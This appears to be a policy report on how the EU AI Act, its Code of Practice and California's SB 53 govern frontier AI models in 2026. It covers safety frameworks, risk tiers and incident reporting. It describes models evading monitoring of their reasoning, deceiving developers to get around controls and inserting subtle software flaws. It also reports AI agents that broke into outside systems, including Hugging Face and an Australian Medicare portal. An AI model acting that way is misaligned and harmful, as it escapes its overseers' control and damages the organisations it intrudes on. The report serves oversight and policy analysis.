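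Outsiders also cannot tell how the Commission has applied its definition of a model. AIAL could not establish why OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both came from the same pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model, and one notification could cover both. If they came from separate runs, OpenAI would have had to assess each against the threshold. AIAL believes both present systemic risks, but it lacks the training records to determine whether they are one model or two.

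Under the EU Act, the Commission can tell the public more than the US Commerce Department did without publishing the notifications. It could list each model when the model reaches the market, with the date it entered the systemic-risk tier and whether it qualified through compute or designation. The Commission could keep the compute figures, methods and any arguments against classification confidential. Researchers could then compare the list with their own estimates and ask the Commission about any model that seemed to be missing.

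## The EU's risk duties and the Code of Practice in their first year

Notifying the European Commission is only the first duty of a systemic-risk model's provider. Article 55 of the AI Act adds four that concern the model's safety. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave
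- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, sale or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- give the model and the hardware it runs on adequate cybersecurity

The article does not specify how much testing is required or how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it is unclear what "assess and mitigate" means in practice. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is meant to fill that gap. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter covers only those in the systemic-risk tier.

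The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. That was realistic in mid-2025, when Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP included models from 12 developers. But the experts warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to limit the tier to the most advanced ones.

### One model's path through the Code

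Suppose a company that has signed the Code notifies the Commission on 24 September 2026 of its first systemic-risk model, which it plans to launch on 1 March 2027. Under the Code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it would have these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2026 | Confirm its safety framework, within four weeks of notifying |
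| 29 October 2026 | Give the AI Office the unredacted framework, within five business days of confirming it |
| 1 March 2027 | Finish a full risk assessment and send the model report by launch |
| 1 September 2027 | Send an updated report if the model is still among its most capable, with some exceptions |
| 1 March 2028 | Review whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it |

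The framework describes how the company will assess and reduce risks. For each major risk, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do and outlines the safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must be beyond what its model has reached. The company also forecasts when one of its models will exceed the highest tier already reached. Because the framework is due months before launch, the company has to commit to these rules before it knows how the finished model performs. It can change them later, but has to record what it changed and why.

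The framework also assigns responsibility for risk. The Code presumes that a company has assigned it properly if a board committee oversees the work, research or product executives manage the risks, a separate executive monitors them, and an internal auditor or similar person checks the system. The monitoring executive cannot also run research or product development. Companies may have found these rules hard to apply. In October 2026, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which explains how to interpret them and includes a detailed checklist.

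Next, the company identifies the model's risks. The Code requires every signatory to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. The company must also look for others. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how harm could happen, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. An estimate can be as simple as "moderate" or as specific as a range of percentages.

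Suppose tests in January 2027 suggest the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places that ability in the second of three tiers. The imagined company's framework requires filters on biological questions at this tier, so the company adds them, but testers get past them too often. The company cannot launch the model yet. It strengthens the filters, limits some biological uses to vetted customers, and repeats the assessment. It can launch the model once it finds the risk acceptable with a safety margin, in case the tests underestimated the model or the safeguards fail.

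In the model report, the company must then justify this decision to the AI Office by explaining why the risks are acceptable and describing the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The report also covers all relevant test results, the safeguards and their limitations, any available reports from outside evaluators, and plans for developing the model over the next six months.

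For each relevant test, the company includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection makes it harder to show only flattering examples, but if a model behaves dangerously in 5% of attempts, there is a 77% chance that five examples will show no dangerous behavior.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report before launch. The company may send it on launch day, or up to 15 business days later (22 March in this example) if the Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. In that case, the company must still send an interim report without delay, with its justification for launching. If the Office disagreed, the model would therefore usually already be on sale.

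After launch, the company monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It also gives independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay them from publishing their findings by more than 30 business days. An exception covers models that are similar to, or safer than, one already assessed as safe.

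The Code also exempts a model from its cybersecurity requirements if the model is less capable than one anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Article 55 contains no such exemption. As downloadable models improve, more older closed models will qualify for the Code's exemption.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The Code sets no maximum level of risk. Each company writes its own risk tiers and decides whether its model is safe enough, so two companies could both follow the Code and still reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

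Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this leaves the AI Office enforcing standards that companies largely define for themselves. Two of her three examples come from OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a request during a test of its dangerous abilities, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success, a cautious choice that risks overestimating the danger. OpenAI also found that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released it anyway and treated its underlying alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main safeguard. Better tests alone could not have settled whether that was acceptable. In her third example, Anthropic decided not to give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, a few days before the company committed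 to embedding outside evaluators.

The Code does make some of these decisions visible, at least to the AI Office. It lists reasoning that has become harder for people to read as an example of a change to explain in a model report. The written justifications also give officials specific claims to challenge. They are much less useful for comparing companies, because each company chooses its own tiers and tests.

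Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, and to require each company to explain its decision at every point. Officials could then see when one company's choices differed from everyone else's, without telling companies what to choose. She does not propose fixed limits, which would solve the problem but could quickly become outdated.

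### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
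| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

An earlier version of the Commission's list had 28 companies besides xAI. Eight small firms have since disappeared from it, and AI Studio Delta has joined. The Commission does not explain the departures, but it confirms in its FAQ that signatories can withdraw at any time. None of the eight was a leading developer, so their absence makes little difference to the safety chapter.

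The total number of signatures is a poor measure of that chapter's reach, because many signatories are unlikely to have a systemic-risk model. Of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only five have signed the chapter: Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. But those five made at least 23 of the list's 33 models. Meta and Nvidia have not signed, nor have the list's three Chinese developers, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu.

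Anthropic supported the Code because it believes developers should have to document how they assess and reduce risks, and because the required frameworks build on Anthropic's own policy. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI presented the Code as a way to comply with the Act and announced that it would sign if the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the text. Google signed but warned of unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

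xAI accepted the safety chapter while calling other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules "clearly over-reach". Meta rejected the whole Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

Companies also had a practical reason to sign. For signatories, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, which makes the Commission's demands more predictable. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

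### How a company that did not sign shows compliance

A provider that refuses the Code still has all the duties in Article 55. If it follows neither the Code nor a recognised European standard, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". xAI must do this for transparency and copyright. Meta must do it for both of those, and also for safety if it has a systemic-risk model subject to the duties.

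The Act does not define "adequate". The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's (a gap analysis), and warn that they may receive more requests for information. Non-signatories can still choose different methods, but they may have to explain why those methods work as well as the Code's. The Code therefore has some influence even over companies that rejected it, which partly supports the American complaint. Allowing alternatives also lets a company use a better method without waiting for the Commission to revise the Code.

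Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026 and says the model matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, but it published no benchmark results, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. Constantin adds that Meta has not said whether it will publish the model's weights. Publishing them could exempt Meta from some of the Act's documentation duties, but the exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, and Muse Wonder is probably one if it is as capable as Meta claims.

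Meta updated its safety framework on 14 July 2025, four days after the Commission published the Code. It is not publicly known whether Meta has offered the framework to the Commission as its alternative means of compliance.

### Frameworks, model reports and dialogues

Most of the first year's visible output consists of safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares companies' frameworks with the Code, gives these dates for the versions current in November 2025:

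| Company | Framework | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 | 14 July 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |

Only the xAI and Google DeepMind versions appeared after the duties began. That timing is consistent with the Code having influenced them, but companies also revise these documents for their own reasons. The comparison includes DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name) and Alibaba Cloud, but lists no framework for any of them.

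Documents written for the new laws came later. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost ten months after the EU duties began. It is both the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the Code and the company's safety framework under California's law. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. In July 2026, Anthropic also listed a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Keeping two documents lets a company change its own policy without changing what it tells regulators it will do, but makes it harder for outsiders to know which promises the law backs.

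The Code requires measurable tiers for all four of its named risks, but in its public document OpenAI provides none for harmful manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release manages many of these risks better than testing it beforehand. The full version for the AI Office may contain more detail.

The Code also requires a new report on a company's most capable models every six months, with exceptions, including one for models whose capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed. OpenAI's version of that exception requires only that capabilities have not "materially" changed. If a model became more likely to deceive users without becoming more capable, the Code would require a new report at the six-month mark, but OpenAI's wording might not. OpenAI separately promises an update if it has reason to think its original safety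 justification no longer holds, which could cover the same case.

The AI Office receives model reports confidentially, and there is no public count of them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies publish summaries only when needed to reduce risks. OpenAI publishes system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, but these are not evidence of what it sent to the AI Office. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI cites its system cards, outside testers and Preparedness Framework as support for the Code, though it had all of them before the Code existed.

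Before it could enforce the rules, the AI Office worked with companies mainly through the technical compliance dialogues and a taskforce of signatories. It has not published the results of the dialogues. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, which is meant to help companies interpret the Code consistently. Most signatories joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The taskforce's membership list is public, but there is little evidence of what the taskforce has changed.

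In March 2026, an AI Office official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, according to Bertuzzi. This is still the clearest sign of difficulty, but the complaint was about the rules for all general-purpose models, so it does not show that any company withheld a safety report.

### Training-data summaries as a test of compliance

Outsiders can check one document included in the official's complaint, the public summary of a model's training data. In August 2026, when enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one. If each summary covered one model, about two-thirds of the required summaries would exist. The true share is uncertain because some companies use one summary for a family of models and it can be unclear whether a new release counts as a separate model.

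AIAL searched companies' websites and graded 38 of the summaries against the Act and the Commission's explanatory notes, using a method that its researchers had published in a peer-reviewed paper. The typical grade was C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. AIAL called the analysis preliminary, and the grades depend on how much detail its researchers think the law requires, but many of the faults they found are easy to check:

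- No company listed the specific websites it had collected data from, although the official template asks for them.
- Most companies said they used Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, without saying which version.
- Some, including Mistral, did not identify the software that collects their data, which website owners need to know if they want to block it.
- xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material in its section on illegal content.

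The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's are in a general help article, *EU AI Act*, instead of with its documentation for each model. The article also covers banned uses of AI and the labelling of AI-generated content.

These results measure general compliance with the Act rather than safety work, because the European Commission lists the summary among the duties for all general-purpose models. A company could publish an excellent summary but test its model badly, or do the reverse.

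The results still give some reason to doubt that companies' confidential safety documents are complete. Training-data summaries are public and follow a template, so a company that omits required details from them might also do so in a model report that only the AI Office sees. But companies have a particular reason to be vague about training data, because copyright holders are suing several of them over it. AIAL found that no summary mentioned any data source involved in those lawsuits. Companies have less reason to hide their safety tests from a regulator that must keep them confidential, unless the results are bad. xAI treated safety and copyright differently, accepting the Code's safety chapter but rejecting its copyright rules.

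## California's SB 53: safety frameworks and transparency reports

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office receives companies' safety documents in confidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a framework for SB 53, but there is no public count of the confidential summaries sent to California.

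### Who has which duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its $500 million revenue test to the previous calendar year and counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, including its parent company. A small laboratory that belongs to a big company is therefore classed as large.

Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing developer can pass the threshold months before it counts as large. A developer that earned $450 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026 would not count as large until 1 January 2027, and could release several models before then under the lighter rules.

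| Subject | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report | Basic facts about each new frontier model | The same facts, plus summaries of risk assessments |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Regular summaries to the state |
| False statements | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | Also banned if they concern whether it follows its framework |
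| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; staff must receive notice of their rights | Also an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Both groups must also report serious incidents. But a smaller developer that ignores these duties faces no civil penalty under SB 53, because the penalty clause covers only large developers. Its employees can still sue if it retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

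### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

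- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property loss.

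The condition about human oversight matters most for cyberattacks. If criminals used a model to write attack code, directed each step themselves and caused $2 billion in damage, the attack would probably fall outside the definition because people supervised the model. The same attack would count if the model had run it alone. Help with weapons counts whether or not people supervise the model.

The single-incident rule is another limit. A thousand separate $2 million frauds would also cost $2 billion, but a court might not treat them as one incident. California's list omits harmful manipulation, which every signatory of the EU Code must assess.

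### What a framework must contain

A large developer's framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects. They include:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it applies as a result
- how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside assessors and of national and international standards
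- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
- how it manages risks from internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight

For most of these subjects, the law sets no minimum. It does not require a company to hire outside assessors or reach a particular level of security. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers would only have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that never uses outside assessors could probably meet the requirement by saying so.

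SB 53 requires a covered company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its safety framework. The company can redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must generally explain what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years.

A company can also change its framework without permission. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could relax a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. The transparency report due on 2 March would then summarise an assessment made under a threshold the public had not yet seen.

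### Who published a framework

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to outline its compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic described the resulting Frontier Compliance Framework as largely an evolution of practices it had followed for years under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It called the new document "our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements" and kept the older policy as a voluntary one.

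OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) almost five months after the law took effect. It states that, under the California law, "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". The document is also new, though OpenAI explained that it applies relevant parts of the existing Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations. It is unclear which document OpenAI relied on between January and May, though the Preparedness Framework is the obvious candidate.

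| Company | Document | Date | Relation to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | New document for the law, based largely on existing practice |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | New document for California and the EU, based partly on existing policy |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | September 2025 | Existing policy; role under SB 53 not established |
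| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Existing policy; role under SB 53 not established |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 | July 2025 | Existing policy; role under SB 53 not established |

The Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta documents were the current versions in November 2025, and all three predate the law's signing. The companies may have replaced them since, or published separate documents for California. The same is true of Microsoft and Amazon. Both have revenue far above $500 million, but neither had a model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, so it is uncertain whether the law required them to publish a framework.

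That uncertainty makes it hard to identify developers that failed to publish what the law requires. SB 53 does not require companies to register as frontier developers or disclose their training compute. A company without a published framework may have broken the law or may never have trained a model above the threshold.

In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid separate Californian requirements by asking the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code, or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The Legislature accepted only a narrow version of this idea. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) can let developers follow a federal standard for incident reports if that standard is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. OpenAI later avoided some duplication by writing one framework for both California and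 the EU.

### How much the law leaves to developers

Anthropic and OpenAI both cover cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Anthropic also names sabotage by an AI model as a risk alongside loss of control, while OpenAI includes a similar ability in its loss-of-control category. One of OpenAI's examples is a model that can insert subtle software flaws that survive expert review.

The thresholds are more important than the labels, because they determine when a company regards a model as more dangerous. OpenAI divides both cyberattacks and loss of control into three tiers:

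| Tier | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model helps about as much as public sources, or gives material help with known methods | It completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | It gives small organisations a substantial advantage, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | It roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
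| 3 | Without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | It outperforms leading experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

SB 53 did not require this much detail. Developers must describe their thresholds, which can have several tiers, but a single threshold is enough. If a model could break into a reasonably well-protected company network once a person had chosen the target, OpenAI would probably place it in the second tier. A rival whose only threshold was the ability to attack critical systems without any human help could conclude that the same model needed no extra safeguards, and both companies could be complying with SB 53.

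OpenAI also leaves itself room for judgement within its tiers. It uses a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a tier, and it promises "appropriate" safeguards without assigning particular ones to each tier. It reports that it has sometimes, as a precaution, treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule that out, but this report does not commit it to doing so every time.

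OpenAI's main definition is narrower than the statute because it mentions risks of more than 50 deaths, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries. If a model helped with a chemical attack that badly injured 60 people but killed nobody, the harm would be large enough under the law. OpenAI separately states that its risk categories include catastrophic risks as California defines them, so the narrower wording probably would not excuse the company.

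The difference on internal use could matter more. OpenAI applies its processes to internal models "in some cases", specifically for the risk that they circumvent oversight. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use generally, and gives circumvention as one example. A model that helped an employee develop a weapon would also be an internal risk, even if it never circumvented oversight.

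### Transparency reports at release

Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

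A smaller developer can provide all of this without mentioning any safety tests. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, explain how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe other steps they took under their frameworks. No state official has to approve the report before release.

Developers decide when an update is substantial enough to need a new report, and must explain in their framework how they decide. Giving outsiders a model mainly for testing or help with development does not count as a release. A company can therefore run a long trial with outside evaluators before any report is due.

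The law lets developers use a system card as the transparency report. Anthropic and OpenAI already published system cards, so the law's effect would be clearer if a large developer had planned to release a covered model without one but then published one.

### What Cal OES receives and discloses

Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and informs the agency. A company that followed the three-month schedule from January 2026 would have sent its third summary by about the start of October.

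SB 53 does not specify what the summary should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little guidance on this, even though companies increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research. It proposes that developers disclose a model's capabilities, how the company uses it, the safeguards around it and who is responsible for it. Without an agreed list, one company could describe the exact permissions of its AI agents while another sent a paragraph concluding that the risk was low.

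Because the law refers to "any assessment", a developer that made none during a quarter might argue that it had nothing to summarise. But its framework must explain how it assesses internal risks, and it must follow that framework. Unless the framework was very vague, the developer could not avoid the duty for long by doing no assessments.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the agency's web page on the law, provides a secure portal for the summaries and incident reports. It does not list who has used the portal or how often. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety, which is plausible for a document describing weaknesses in an unreleased model.

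From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report on incidents, with anonymised and combined information. The report does not have to cover the internal-use summaries, so even the number of companies that submitted one may remain secret unless Cal OES chooses to publish it. The law also requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but not the summaries, although the summaries may be the state's only regular source of information about unreleased models.

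### False statements and whistleblowers

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This exemption probably protects a developer whose honest forecast turns out to be wrong, but probably not one that conceals a failed safety test to make a model look safe. The state may learn that a company's document is misleading only if someone who works there reports it.

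The law protects employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on any investigation.

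SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role might discover a serious danger and not be protected.

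SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which gives that engineer some protection when reporting violations of the law. That protection doesn't extend to reporting a danger that breaks no rule, such as a risky training method that the company's framework allows. Because SB 53 leaves so much to the framework, such cases could be common. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about reports from covered employees.

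### A description or an enforceable promise

Critics argue that SB 53 mostly makes companies describe what they already do. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and that a frontier model does not have to meet any substantive safety standard before release. The Legislature itself found that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

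Supporters reply that making a voluntary promise enforceable is a real change. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn years of company commitments into public accountability. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, argued that under it companies could no longer quietly abandon their commitments as their models became more capable or competition increased.

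How much this adds depends on how precisely a company words its promise. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. The Attorney General would have a strong case if OpenAI released a model after its own assessment found the risk unacceptable. But if OpenAI called the risk acceptable on weak evidence, the state would have to show that a "holistic" judgement was wrong enough to breach the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

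The law may therefore discourage precise promises, because a vague framework makes penalties less likely. Companies can also put their more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and includes a section on external review of its risk reports. Because Anthropic keeps that policy separate from its compliance framework, dropping the external review would probably not breach SB 53 unless the framework also promised it. The ban on false statements would still apply if Anthropic falsely claimed that a review had taken place.

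The supporters' case is stronger when a company removes a clear safeguard from its framework than when it weakens one gradually. The company has to publish the change and explain it, which gives employees, journalists and officials something specific to challenge. But SB 53 does not let the state reject the explanation on the grounds that the new safeguard is too weak.

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the law mainly as a way to collect evidence for later policy. It argues that companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state should let them design their safeguards and then verify their claims. It leaves open how detailed a framework should be, and argues that California needs more capacity to evaluate models.

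Governor Newsom has since moved closer to the critics. In September 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require independent verification of the frameworks (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Newsom announced the resulting recommendations in November, which called for the state to set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies. If the Legislature adopted that proposal, a developer could no longer satisfy the law just by following a weak framework of its own.

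## Reporting incidents: what regulators were told in 2026

AI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks on their own, broke into outside organisations' computer systems several times in 2026. These incidents were the first serious test of the reporting duties in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. OpenAI reported at least two incidents to the EU's AI Office. There is no public record of a report to California, where such reports are confidential. Neither the AI Office nor California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has published a count of the reports it has received.

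### What developers must report, and when

The serious-incident reports that Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must include possible corrective measures. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
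- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines of two to 15 days for an initial report and allows for exceptional circumstances. These periods begin when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

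The California Legislature chose a narrower definition for SB 53, which calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in actual harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
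- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

| Event | EU Code: initial report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it fits one of the four categories |
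| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | 15 days, if it fits one of the four categories |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days, if it fits one of the four categories |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, if it fits one of the four categories |
| Model deceives its developer, with no harm yet | No deadline of its own | 15 days, if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
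| Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours |

California's 15-day reports go to Cal OES, while the 24-hour report goes to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police. The 24-hour report is less useful as an early warning than it looks, because it covers only critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have already happened.

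SB 53's whistleblower rules use a slightly broader definition, which also covers a theft of model weights that causes only property damage. A company might therefore not have to report such a theft, even if it has staff whose job includes preventing one and who are legally protected if they raise the danger.

The EU process also lasts longer. The Code requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. If a signatory learns on 1 June that its model took part in a serious cyberattack, and resolves the incident on 20 July, its initial report is due by 6 June, an interim report by 4 July and a final report by 18 September. If the attack met California's definition, the developer would have to file only one report there, by 16 June, which it could choose to amend later.

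The EU also requires more detail than California. An initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company must later add an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as near misses. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model.

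The European Commission published a template for the EU reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template has no clear field for marking a report as initial, interim or final, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. The firm adds that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

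### Whether a hack counts as a serious incident

The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, although they are not among the Act's four harms. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, so a company could argue that it has to report a breach only if it also causes one of the four harms. The five-day deadline would still matter on that reading, because it would replace the 15-day limit when a breach seriously damaged property.

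Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Commission's non-binding guidelines support the broader reading, in which a serious breach is reportable in itself. The European Commission's (2025) separate draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems and not the duty in Article 55.

This uncertainty matters because most of the known incidents in 2026 were intrusions that caused no known injuries.

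| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned | What authorities heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | By 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | OpenAI reported it to the AI Office; date unclear |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June | Probably August | September | OpenAI told Australia in September |
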